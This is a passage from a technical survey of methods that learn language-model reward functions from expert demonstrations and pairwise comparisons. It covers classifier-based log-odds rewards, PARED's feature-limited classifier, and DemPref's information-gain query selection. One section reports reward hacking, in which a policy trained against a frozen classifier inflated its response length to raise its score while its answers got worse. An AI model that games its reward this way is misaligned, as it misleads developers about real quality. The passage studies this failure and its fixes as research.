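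Sun and van der Schaar show that fine-tuning on the demonstrations minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\|\pi)$, whereas training a policy on this reward, by maximising the average log-odds, minimises the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_E)$. Fine-tuning mainly penalises a policy for giving low probability to what the expert writes, while the reverse divergence penalises it for writing what the expert would almost never write. Suppose an expert includes a method of self-harm in 0.1 per cent of replies and the policy does so in 5 per cent. The fine-tuning penalty for this difference is about 0.05, and the reverse penalty is about 0.15. If the expert's rate fell towards zero, the fine-tuning penalty would hardly change, while the reverse penalty would grow without limit.

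The log-odds measure how the expert differs from one policy, so a safe habit that both share earns no reward. If the policy never gives hazardous detail in the training samples, the classifier has no evidence against such detail, and a policy that later started giving it might lose no reward. The signal also weakens as the policy becomes more like the expert. When the two write the same things equally often, the ideal classifier outputs 0.5 for everything.

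### Learning the reward and the policy together

One way to keep the reward up to date is to learn it alongside the policy. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, state this as a two-level optimisation:

$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log \pi_r(y|x)\big], \qquad \pi_r = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

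The inner problem finds the policy that a given reward would produce. The outer problem looks for the reward whose policy makes the expert's answers most probable. If the reward has adjustable parameters $\theta$, the slope of the outer objective is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

Each step raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers the reward of the policy's answers. The second term, which lowers the reward, serves the same purpose as the normaliser in the previous section and is estimated using samples from the policy.

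In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) pair each expert answer with a response from the current policy, automatically label the expert answer as preferred, and fit the reward model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They then improve the policy by reinforcement learning or a similar method, draw new responses and repeat. The labels are reasonable while the policy is clearly worse than the expert, but they become arbitrary as its answers approach the expert's in quality.

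Li and colleagues argue that the two-level method is less extreme than fine-tuning, and give an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives each answer a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is the third answer. Fine-tuning moves all the probability to that answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, the two-level solution gives it a probability of $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$. When $R/\beta = 2$, this is 0.79, and the other two answers get about 0.11 each. (The published table doubles the two smaller probabilities, so its entries add up to more than one.) The solution is less extreme because the reward is capped. An uncapped reward can produce any policy the starting model allows, including the one fine-tuning would find. With few demonstrations, the benefit therefore depends on what limits the reward model, whether that is a cap, a short list of features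 or the way a neural network generalises.

Zeng and colleagues also bound the error from having a finite number of demonstrations. For a given reward function, the likelihood computed from $n$ demonstrations is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

$$(C_r - C_p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, where $C_r$ is the largest possible reward and $C_p$ is the lowest log-probability the starting model gives any response. For whole responses $C_p$ is a large negative number. If $C_r$ is 10 and $C_p$ is −200, which are invented but moderate values, the 95 per cent bound is 12.8 for 500 demonstrations and 4.5 for 4,000. An error of 12.8 in a log-likelihood is large enough to hide nearly any difference between candidate reward functions. The bound is a worst case, so it doesn't show that 500 demonstrations are too few, but it gives no assurance that they are enough.

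In their summarisation experiment, the expert was a 6.9-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained with human feedback. A 1-billion-parameter model learned from 10,000 summaries written by the expert. The smaller model's win rate against the expert, as judged by an OpenAI model, rose from 24 per cent after fine-tuning to 33 per cent after joint learning.

Their second experiment, which is more relevant to safety, used the existing answers in UltraChat, a public dialogue dataset, as demonstrations. The team tested the reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Over two rounds, average accuracy rose from 55.9 to 69.8 per cent, and accuracy on the chat category rose from 37.3 to 79.6 per cent. But accuracy on the safety category fell from 62.2 to 48.9 per cent, about the level of chance, which the average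 alone would not reveal. This is probably because few of the UltraChat pairs contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one, so the reward model had little chance to learn the distinction.

Li and colleagues used 10,000 preferred answers from Anthropic-HH as demonstrations. In this dataset, annotators chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses, so a preferred answer may still not have been a good one. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters scored higher after reward learning than after fine-tuning. But the same public reward model selected the 10,000 answers and graded the results, so the test partly measured how well each method learned that model's preferences. A separate check used the rejected answers, which no method had trained on. The fine-tuned model gave these a higher probability than the preferred answers, while both versions of reward learning did the reverse.

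### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Joint learning needs two large networks and repeated sampling. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, avoid training a reward model. They fine-tune the original model, $\pi_0$, on the demonstrations to get $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, and define the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

This is the classifier's log density ratio with the fine-tuned model's probability in place of the expert's. Both probabilities are available, so the developer can compute the reward exactly for any response. The developer then trains the fine-tuned model further on this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

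A model can improve by maximising a reward derived from itself because the reward pushes it further in the direction that fine-tuning has already moved it. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of one reply from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowered that of another from 0.2 to 0.1, so the first is now twice as likely as the second. With the fine-tuned model as the reference, the optimal policy makes the first reply 32 times as likely as the second when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 2,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.2$. Zhang and colleagues used both values of $\beta$, although a short training run stops well before the optimum. Training on this reward also amplifies any accidental effect of fine-tuning, such as a preference for a phrase the expert happened to repeat.

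The method can use prompts for which no expert answer exists, since the reward needs only a prompt and a response. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is useful when good answers are scarce and prompts are plentiful. Their experiments did not test this case, since the demonstrations came mainly from a mixture of 11 instruction datasets with 326,000 examples, and in some runs GPT-4 wrote another 9,000. Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 30.0 on tests of instruction following, mathematics, science questions and chat after ordinary fine-tuning, and 32.4 after training on the log ratio. Fine-tuning for longer instead lowered the average to 24.2. None of the tests measured safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that poor demonstrations or overfitting during fine-tuning weaken the reward on new prompts.

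A log ratio that helps to train a policy may still be unreliable for scoring other text. SPIN, an earlier method, trains a policy to prefer demonstrations to its own samples and uses a log ratio as its implicit reward. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, one round of SPIN raised the policy's score on a chat benchmark from 5.37 to 6.16, but the implicit reward scored the better response higher in only 43.8 per cent of RewardBench comparisons. An explicit reward model did so in 68.5 per cent after one round of joint learning. The difference in accuracy matters if a developer wants to use the reward to filter another model's outputs.

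### When the reward learns who wrote the text

The classifier predicts whether the expert or the model wrote a reply, and safety is only one of the clues. In an invented example, the expert avoids hazardous detail in 99 per cent of replies and the model in 60 per cent. The expert also thanks the user in 95 per cent of replies and the model in 5 per cent. If the two habits are independent, the ideal log-odds that the expert wrote a reply are as follows.

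| Reply | Log-odds that the expert wrote it |
|---|---|
| Safe, thanks the user | 3.4 |
| Hazardous, thanks the user | −0.7 |
| Safe, no thanks | −2.4 |
| Hazardous, no thanks | −6.6 |

A hazardous reply with a polite opening scores higher than a safe reply without one. These scores come from a perfect classifier, so more demonstrations or longer training would only reproduce them more accurately. The classifier correctly estimates the probability that the expert wrote each text, but that probability is not a measure of safety. Joint learning has the same problem because it always labels the expert's text as better. The log ratio has it too, because fine-tuning copies the expert's mannerisms along with the expert's judgement.

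Sun and van der Schaar instead fine-tune the model on the demonstrations and use the fine-tuned model's responses as the positive examples. They then train the classifier to separate these from the original model's responses. The classifier's data doesn't include the expert's own text. Both sets of responses come from versions of the same model, so they share its vocabulary and limits, and the classifier can't rely on features of the expert's text that the model is unable to imitate.

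The ideal score for this classifier is $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, which is the reward in Self-Rewarding PPO. The method therefore can't remove a mannerism that the model can copy. If the fine-tuned model thanks the user in 90 per cent of replies, the reward for doing so drops only slightly, from about 5.9 to 5.1 on the log-odds scale. The method protects best against rewarding style when the expert is much more capable than the student, because much of the expert's style is then beyond what the student can copy.

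In the 2024 harmlessness experiment, the expert was GPT-4 and the student was GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The team sent GPT-4 the 42,500 training prompts from the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data, but a content filter blocked about 40 per cent of the answers, leaving 25,600 demonstrations. The prompts left without an expert answer may well have included the most dangerous requests.

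The team used the reward to pick the best of N responses from the fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 judged the results. The selected responses won 67.7 per cent of comparisons with the fine-tuned model's ordinary responses, tied 14.7 per cent and lost 17.6 per cent. Against responses selected by a reward model trained on human comparisons, they won 42.2 per cent, tied 35.1 per cent and lost 22.7 per cent. In a separate test with other reward models as judges, using the fine-tuned model's samples as positive examples worked better than using the demonstrations directly, as expected from the argument about authorship.

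On this task, a reward learned from demonstrations therefore matched or beat one learned from human comparisons. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the outcome, so responses that sounded like GPT-4 had an advantage whether or not they were safer. The experiment also used 25,600 demonstrations, so it provides little evidence about learning from a few.

### Restricting the reward to named features

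Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, leave the expert's answers in the training data and limit what the classifier can see. Their method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, each from 1 to 10, which another language model, Gemma 3 27B, assigns
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical model infers from the words
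- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The classifier is a logistic regression on these eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. It has no direct access to the wording, so a polite opening can affect the reward only by changing the eight numbers. A developer can read the weights to see what the reward favours, but the reward can't capture anything the features leave out. It also depends on how Gemma scores harmlessness, because the demonstrations only determine how to weigh those scores against the other features.

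PARED uses $\log D$ as its reward instead of the log-odds, where $D$ is the classifier's probability that the expert wrote the response. Both rank responses in the same order, but $\log D$ can't rise above zero, so a response that already looks like the expert's gains little reward from looking more like it. When $D$ goes from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the log-odds rise by 2.3 and $\log D$ by only 0.009.

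The expert in the paper's title is GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, which wrote all the demonstrations. It answered each prompt twice. For one answer, its instructions were to assume an adult user and to answer risky questions with warnings where possible. For the other, they were to assume a child of about 9 to 13 and to refuse when in doubt. Half the prompts came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and half from the harmlessness part. Each audience had its own classifier, but a single policy learned to serve both. Because GPT-5.1 was following written rules, its answers were probably more consistent than a group of clinicians' would have been.

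The team first tested how well the classifier could separate GPT-5.1's expert answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a random expert answer scores higher than a random model answer, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUC was 0.833 for adults, 0.910 for children and 0.875 for the two combined. The team then held the author constant by comparing GPT-5.1's demonstrations with answers it gave under neutral instructions. AUC fell to 0.676, a loss of more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Some of that loss may reflect real differences in quality, since GPT-5.1 without special instructions is probably also safer than the smaller model. Still, the result suggests that even eight features carry some information about authorship.

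Good separation of GPT-5.1's responses from those of other models led to only modest gains in selecting responses. For each of 800 combinations of prompt and audience, the team scored 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B and compared the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair in both orders, and the team excluded pairs where the verdict changed with the order. The selected response won 58.2 per cent of the remaining comparisons overall, 62.7 per cent for children and 54.1 per cent for adults, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for adults included 50. Recognising GPT-5.1's responses among those of other models is easier than finding the best of 16 similar responses from one model, and Wiliński and colleagues found that the 16 often differed little.

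### 500 demonstrations against 4,000

The larger gains came from training. The starting policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on GPT-5.1's answers, trained it with PARED, or did one after the other. During training, they refitted the classifier to the policy's recent responses. The table shows percentage win rates over the starting model, excluding ties, on 400 new prompts for each audience. Gemini again judged the responses, with instructions to consider safety for the audience first, then helpfulness and clarity.

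| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 57.9 | 79.0 |
| PARED alone | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| PARED after fine-tuning | 65.5 | 85.8 |
| Gemma's two scores as the reward, after fine-tuning | not reported | 73.8 |
| Direct preference optimization, after fine-tuning | not reported | 82.0 |

Direct preference optimization trains a policy on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. Here each pair had an expert answer and a response from the policy.

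Adding PARED after fine-tuning gave a gain of 7.6 points with 500 demonstrations and 6.8 points with 4,000. The number of demonstrations mattered more, since fine-tuning alone on 4,000 did far better than either use of PARED with 500. The learned reward therefore improved results from a small dataset but did not make up for its size. With 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone did not improve the answers for adults, which scored 46.9 per cent, although the answers for children reached 68.6 per cent. Applying PARED afterwards raised these figures to 57.8 and 72.8 per cent. The instruction to refuse when in doubt, used for children, may be easier to learn from 250 examples than the finer judgements the adult instructions called for.

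The improvement from adding PARED after fine-tuning at 500 demonstrations also depends on details of the design that a developer with few demonstrations would struggle to check. When the team removed length from the features, PARED after fine-tuning scored 58.0 per cent, the same as fine-tuning alone in that round of tests, even though they had picked the best checkpoint using the test results, which favours PARED. PARED without fine-tuning reached 70.7 per cent with its checkpoint picked the same way. The runs with and without length differed in other ways too, so they don't isolate the effect of length.

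Comparing PARED with a plain average of Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness scores tests what the demonstrations contribute to the reward. With 4,000 demonstrations and no fine-tuning, PARED won 72.1 per cent and the plain average won 72.4 per cent, so learning the weights from GPT-5.1 made no measurable difference. After fine-tuning, PARED was 12 points ahead. But with Gemma 3 4B as the policy, the order after fine-tuning was reversed, with the plain average winning 75.9 per cent and PARED 61.8. The plain average may have benefited because the 4B policy and the 27B rater belong to the same family. Still, PARED's lead on one small model is weak evidence that learned weights are better than equal ones.

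A further test used different prompts and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the expert. PARED won 71.7 per cent of comparisons without fine-tuning and 66.6 per cent after fine-tuning, while fine-tuning alone won 56.1 per cent. The method therefore works on more than one dataset, though no experiment used human demonstrations and each relied on one automated judge.

### The length shortcut

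The team also trained the fine-tuned Qwen model against a classifier that they fitted once and never updated. During training, the policy's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while expert answers averaged 532. Its win rate over the starting model ended at 58.1 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent after fine-tuning alone, so optimising the reward had made the model considerably worse. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure.

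The weights on length explain how this happened. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, the adult classifier had a weight of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square, and the weights for children were also positive. Ignoring interactions with other features, a rise from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the adult classifier's odds of expert authorship by more than ten. The formula has no term that makes the score level off near the expert's average length. By the end, AUC had fallen to 0.076, so the classifier scored the policy's response above the expert's in about 92 per cent of pairs. A developer can monitor AUC without new labels, and a value well below 0.5 is a clear warning.

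Refitting the classifier during training stopped the policy from gaining reward just by writing longer responses. The policy's longer responses are added to the classifier's examples of model text, so excessive length becomes a sign that the expert did not write a response. With refitting, average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, AUC stayed near 0.54, and the win rate was 85.8 per cent. The policy trained with the refitted classifier beat the one trained with the frozen classifier in 84.2 per cent of direct comparisons.

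A developer who suspects that the policy will exploit a feature can also remove that feature from the classifier. With length removed, the frozen classifier gave 83.7 per cent after fine-tuning and the refitted one 84.6, a difference too small to matter. But the developer has to know which feature the policy will exploit, which is possible with eight named features and much harder with a neural network that reads raw text. Wiliński and colleagues cite work by Damani and colleagues in which classifiers that read whole stories also exploited length and destabilised training, while classifiers that used summarised features were more stable.

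Refitting also did not make the policy more like the expert in every respect. In the successful run after fine-tuning, the distance between the policy's features and the expert's roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the judge's ratings of the responses improved. The demonstrations therefore don't fully account for that improvement.

Refitting also affects whether the developer can reuse the classifier. A frozen classifier stays fixed, so people can inspect and reuse it, but a policy can learn to exploit it. A refitted classifier is updated as the policy changes, until it can barely distinguish the policy's outputs from the expert's, and an AUC of 0.54 is too close to chance for a safety filter. A developer who wants both a better policy and a reward model that can score new outputs needs evidence about which response is safer that doesn't depend on who wrote it.

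## Which output pairs should people be asked to compare?

Comparisons between two replies from the same model can provide such evidence, because authorship can't decide the answer. But a model can produce far more output pairs than experts have time to judge, and the developer would learn almost nothing from many of them. In the worked example, all three candidate reward functions that fit the demonstrations predict that an expert will prefer a supportive refusal over hazardous instructions, so having an expert confirm this wouldn't help the developer choose among the three functions.

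The clearest published method for choosing better questions comes from robotics. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, which uses demonstrations to form a starting belief about the reward and comparisons to refine it. Bıyık and colleagues later improved its rule for choosing questions and added one for when to stop. People in these studies compare robot trajectories (sequences of movements). Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the same mathematics applies to language model replies with named features.

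### The DemPref algorithm

Applied to output pairs, the later version of DemPref works as follows.

1. Collect demonstrations and use them to calculate a starting belief, $b_0(w)$, about the reward weights.
2. For each available output pair, calculate how much the answer should reveal about the weights, and subtract the cost of asking.
3. If no pair is worth its cost, stop and return the current belief.
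4. Otherwise, show the best pair to a qualified person and record the answer.
5. Multiply each candidate's probability by the probability it gave to that answer, rescale so that the total is one, and return to step 2.

If $Q_i$ is the output pair in round $i$ and $q_i$ is the answer, the update in step 5 is

$$b_{i+1}(w) \propto P(q_i \mid Q_i, w)\, b_i(w),$$

where the Bradley–Terry model supplies the probability of the answer. The starting belief in the published algorithm lacks the normaliser discussed earlier, but a developer can use the corrected posterior without changing anything else.

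Demonstrations and comparisons have separate confidence numbers. In most of their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set these to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, so the same difference in reward counts 50 times as much in a comparison. The demonstrations therefore shift the belief about the reward in roughly the right direction but leave it uncertain.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it picks the question that looks best now and ignores what it might ask later. An ideal method would plan a sequence in which each question depends on the earlier answers. That planning problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

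### Volume removal and its flaw

The original DemPref chose questions by volume removal. Before the rescaling in step 5, the candidates' probabilities add up to less than one, and the missing part is the volume that the answer removes. If $\bar p$ is the overall predicted probability that the reviewer will prefer the first reply, averaged over the candidates, the expected volume removed is

$$1 - \bar p^2 - (1-\bar p)^2 = 2\bar p(1-\bar p).$$

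This score is largest, at 0.5, when $\bar p = 0.5$. Volume removal therefore selects the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. If the two replies are identical, the reviewer can only guess, so $\bar p$ is exactly 0.5 and the pair gets the highest possible score, although the answer reveals nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a set of identical options is always an optimal query under this rule.

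The answer to a comparison can be unpredictable because the candidate reward models confidently predict different answers, or because every candidate gives each output a 50% chance of being preferred. Volume removal gives both kinds of pair the same score, even though the answer helps to separate the candidates only in the first case.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier robotics experiments. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes this to imperfect optimisation. A program searching a continuous space of trajectories tends to get stuck at a reasonable pair before it reaches the useless optimum. A developer who scores every pair in a finite list will always find the list's optimum. Repeated samples from one language model are often nearly the same, so volume removal would tend to send experts nearly identical pairs.

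### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain instead, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. Calculating this directly would require a new posterior for each possible answer to each pair. An identity from information theory gives the same quantity using only the predicted answers. Let $p_w$ be the probability that the reviewer prefers the first reply if $w$ is the true set of weights, and let

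$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

be the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$. It is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The information gain is then

$$I(Q) = h(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\big[h(p_w)\big].$$

The first term is the developer's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew the reviewer's reward function. Some would remain because reviewers are not perfectly consistent. A good question has an answer that the developer can't predict but the reviewer can give with confidence. If the two replies are identical, both terms equal 1, so the gain is zero, which is the lowest possible value.

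When there are too many candidates to list, the developer samples weights from the current belief and averages over the sample. Bıyık and colleagues point out that this takes about as much computation as volume removal.

The four-candidate example shows how the two rules differ. After the three demonstrations, "avoid hazard", "refuse" and "support" each have a probability of 0.333, and "give detail" is almost ruled out. The features are hazardous detail, refusal and support, in that order. The three middle columns show the probability, under each surviving candidate, that the reviewer prefers the first reply in the pair.

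| Output pair | Avoid hazard | Refuse | Support | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive refusal (0,1,1) against hazardous detail (1,0,0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| Two identical replies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal (0,1,0) against safe support (0,0,1) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Hazardous detail with support (1,0,1) against bare refusal (0,1,0) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

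The first pair repeats the demonstrations and provides almost no new information. The third separates "refuse" from "support", but "avoid hazard" gives each reply an equal chance of being preferred because neither contains hazardous detail. The last pair is the most informative because the remaining candidates all make confident predictions, and those predictions differ. The developer's uncertainty about the answer is 0.95 bits, of which 0.53 bits come from the reviewer's own uncertainty. Volume removal ranks this pair below the pair of identical replies.

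If the developer asks about the last pair and the reviewer prefers the bare refusal, "avoid hazard" and "refuse" both rise to 0.47, and "support" falls to 0.06. The next question should separate "avoid hazard" from "refuse". A good way to do this is to compare a refusal that leaks hazardous detail, (1,1,0), with a plain safe answer, (0,0,0). This pair would now provide 0.44 bits of information. If the reviewer prefers the plain answer, "avoid hazard" rises to 0.82. Replacing the plain answer with a safe supportive one would increase the information slightly, to 0.47 bits, because "support" would then also strongly predict one answer.

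Two answers of this kind reduce the total uncertainty from 1.59 bits to about 0.83 bits. No number of additional demonstrations like the first three could reduce it that far.

These figures depend on how reliable the reviewer is. The best first question would provide about 0.92 bits of information if the reviewer were perfectly consistent, but 0.17 bits if the reviewer chose the higher-scoring reply only 75 per cent of the time.

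They also assume that one of the four candidates is correct. A reviewer might instead have the weights (−2, 0, 2), and so dislike hazardous detail as much as they value support. Both replies in the best first pair would score zero for this reviewer, who would find it hard to choose between them. The formula's "reviewer uncertainty" is calculated from the four candidates, so it can't account for a difficulty that arises only under other weights. It also leaves out other things that can make a question hard, such as a long reply or a subject outside the reviewer's expertise.

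Bıyık and colleagues reduce this problem by letting people answer "about equal". Their model assumes that people can't perceive differences in reward below some minimum, so a tie is evidence that the two scores are close. Without that option, a choice between equally good replies would look like a slight preference.

### When to stop asking

Each question has a penalty, $c(Q)$, which may reflect how long it takes, how many similar questions the person has already answered, or how hard it is to interpret. The algorithm picks the pair with the largest $I(Q) - c(Q)$ and stops when this difference is negative for every pair. The penalty has to be in bits, so the developer must decide how much information would justify a minute of an expert's time.

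Bıyık and colleagues claim that it is optimal to stop asking questions if and only if no single question is worth its cost. Their proof shows that a series of future questions gives at most as much information in total as the sum of what each would give if asked alone now. This holds if the developer fixes the series in advance, but the algorithm chooses each question based on the last answer, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

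The worked example shows that the rule can stop too early. Suppose we deduct 0.43 bits for every question asked. The best first question is worth 0.426 bits, so a developer following the rule would stop. But if the developer asks it anyway, there is a 63 per cent chance that the reviewer will prefer the refusal, and a question worth 0.47 bits then becomes available. Asking the first question, and the second only after that answer, gives an average net gain of about 0.02 bits. The loss from stopping is tiny here, and the rule remains a reasonable guide.

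In simulations on four robot tasks, the rule stopped the questioning close to the best point. The team had tuned the rule's cost parameter on 100 simulated users and tested it on another 100. A developer with one or two real experts would have no comparable way to tune it.

### Tests on robots

Bıyık and colleagues first used simulations to test whether demonstrations help. They gave a simulated user a known reward function and measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones. One demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm.

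Using three demonstrations instead of one clearly helped on the landing task, but on the driving task it helped only during the first few questions. On the reaching task, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. The team attributes this to the lower quality of the reaching demonstrations, which concentrated the starting belief in the wrong place.

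Fifteen people then trained a physical robot arm in two ways. In one, they gave five demonstrations, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning inferred the reward. In the other, DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions selected by volume removal. Participants judged that the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and more of them would choose DemPref again. Some robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that they didn't reach for the goal when the obstacle stood closer in a new test. But participants didn't find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. The comparison also favours DemPref because many participants struggled to steer the arm, a problem that experts don't have when they write replies to prompts.

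The team compared the two selection rules in further simulations, with 100 random reward functions for each of four tasks. The computer chose from a fixed list of 500,000 random pairs. Learning was faster with information gain on every task, with or without the "about equal" option, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes, especially early on. The option helped volume removal more than information gain, because a pair of identical trajectories is no longer the best choice under volume removal when people can answer "about equal".

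Human participants gave similar results. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and throwing, and 12 answered questions about the physical arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each rule in a random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks, and on the two simulated tasks they said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart. They also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. This is good evidence that information gain is the better rule when the features are few and known, but only indirect evidence about text, where two replies can differ in many ways that the features don't capture.

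Bıyık and colleagues cite later work by Habibian and colleagues, who found that easy and informative questions can mislead people into thinking the robot has learned less than it has. An expert who keeps seeing replies with hazardous detail might similarly conclude that the training is failing.

### Should the demonstrations come first?

Bıyık and colleagues also claim to prove that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the demonstrations, $q^*$ the answers to questions that the developer chose after seeing them, and $\tilde q$ the answers to questions that the developer chose before. The argument is

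$$I(w; \mathcal{D}, q^*) = I(w;\mathcal{D}) + I(w; q^* \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\ge\; I(w;\mathcal{D}) + I(w; \tilde q \mid \mathcal{D}) = I(w; \tilde q, \mathcal{D}).$$

The two equalities split the total information into what the demonstrations provide and what the answers add. The demonstrations provide the same amount in either order, so the totals can differ only through the answers. The answers add at least as much when the questions are chosen with knowledge of the demonstrations as when they are chosen without it, which is the inequality in the middle.

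For a single question this is true by definition, because the developer picks the most informative pair given the demonstrations. It is also true for several questions if the developer can find the best plan for all of them together. But DemPref chooses questions greedily, one at a time. The best first question may overlap with the best later ones, and questions chosen before the demonstrations could complement each other better. The proof doesn't rule this out, so it doesn't establish the theorem for the published algorithm.

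Greedy methods have guarantees when a problem has a property called adaptive submodularity. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) describes this as the condition that a test's expected benefit can only decrease as observations accumulate. Information gain lacks this property, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example, comparing the leaky refusal with the plain safe answer was worth 0.32 bits before the first comparison and 0.44 bits after it. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) concludes that greedily maximizing information gain isn't guaranteed to come within any constant factor of the best strategy. Even with adaptive submodularity, the usual guarantee is about 63 per cent of the optimum, which wouldn't be enough to ensure that the inequality holds.

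Simulations still suggest that the advice is sound. With one demonstration and 15 comparisons, learning was consistently a little better on all four tasks when the demonstration came first. The team used only one demonstration because more would have made the difference even smaller. That demonstration was also the best trajectory in the list of 500,000 pairs, so the test doesn't show whether the advice holds for a careless or unusual expert.

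The theorem assumes that the developer has the right model of how experts produce demonstrations, which is doubtful even for familiar tasks. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did. If the model is wrong, the demonstrations still reduce the measured uncertainty, but they make the developer confident of something false.

Such an error can also keep the algorithm from choosing the pairs that would reveal it, because information gain depends on the developer's current belief. Comparing the supportive refusal with hazardous detail has an information gain of only 0.002 bits because the developer is already sure of the answer. If the demonstrations had wrongly ruled out "give detail", this pair would test the mistake directly, but the algorithm would almost never choose it. Even if it did, three contrary answers would only make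 "give detail" as likely as "avoid hazard". A developer can guard against this by reserving some of the expert's time for random pairs, or for pairs that test what the demonstrations seem to have settled.

The theorem also assumes that demonstrations are passive, meaning that the developer takes whatever the expert provides. But a language model developer can choose the prompts, and after a few comparisons may know which prompt would best separate the remaining candidates. It could be better to wait until then to ask for some of the demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues note that when more than one source of information is active, the best order may depend on how informative and costly each is.

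### Choosing from a language model's samples

A robot's software can search for a trajectory with almost any combination of features that the robot can physically produce, but a language model developer usually has to sample replies from the model and choose among them. Sixteen replies to one prompt give 120 pairs, so there are usually enough pairs to choose from. But if the replies don't differ in some respect, the developer can't use them to ask people about that difference.

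If the model's samples never include hazardous detail, the leaky refusal and the supportive reply with hazardous detail are both unavailable. The best remaining first question is the bare refusal against safe support, at 0.32 bits. Under both "avoid hazard" and "give detail", either reply in every available pair is equally likely to be preferred, so comparisons cannot change the odds between these two hypotheses. The developer has to rely entirely on the demonstrations for evidence that hazardous detail is bad.

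Rare behaviour causes nearly the same problem. If one reply in 1,000 is a refusal that leaks hazardous detail, a batch of 16 has only a 1.6 per cent chance of containing one. These failures are often the replies a safety reward model most needs to score correctly.

The developer can create the missing contrast by editing a reply, instructing a model to write a flawed version, or sampling from an older or less careful model. Each method brings back some of the authorship problem. An edited reply, for example, may differ from an ordinary one in ways unrelated to safety. Producing both replies in a pair the same way helps reduce these differences.

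Palan and colleagues' full method adds another source of contrast by keeping the demonstration as a third option beside the two generated trajectories. The person ranks all three, and if they prefer one of the new trajectories, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. This guarantees at least one reasonably good option, which matters when the model's samples are all poor. With text, however, the expert's reply may stand out by its style, and an expert who recognises their own work may rank it first for that reason.

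Experts also tend to receive questions in batches, because few will wait for the model to update after each answer. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), who present the software library *APReL* for this kind of learning, warn that the pairs with the highest individual scores are often nearly identical. The same contrast between a refusal and a hazardous answer may appear under hundreds of prompts, and each copy scores highly until an expert has judged one of them.

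In the example, a developer who asks the best first question twice in one batch gets 0.43 bits from the first copy and an average of only 0.20 bits from the second. If the second question instead compares the leaky refusal with safe support, it adds 0.37 bits. The library therefore includes methods that select a varied subset from a shortlist of informative questions. One method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist and discards the less informative one.

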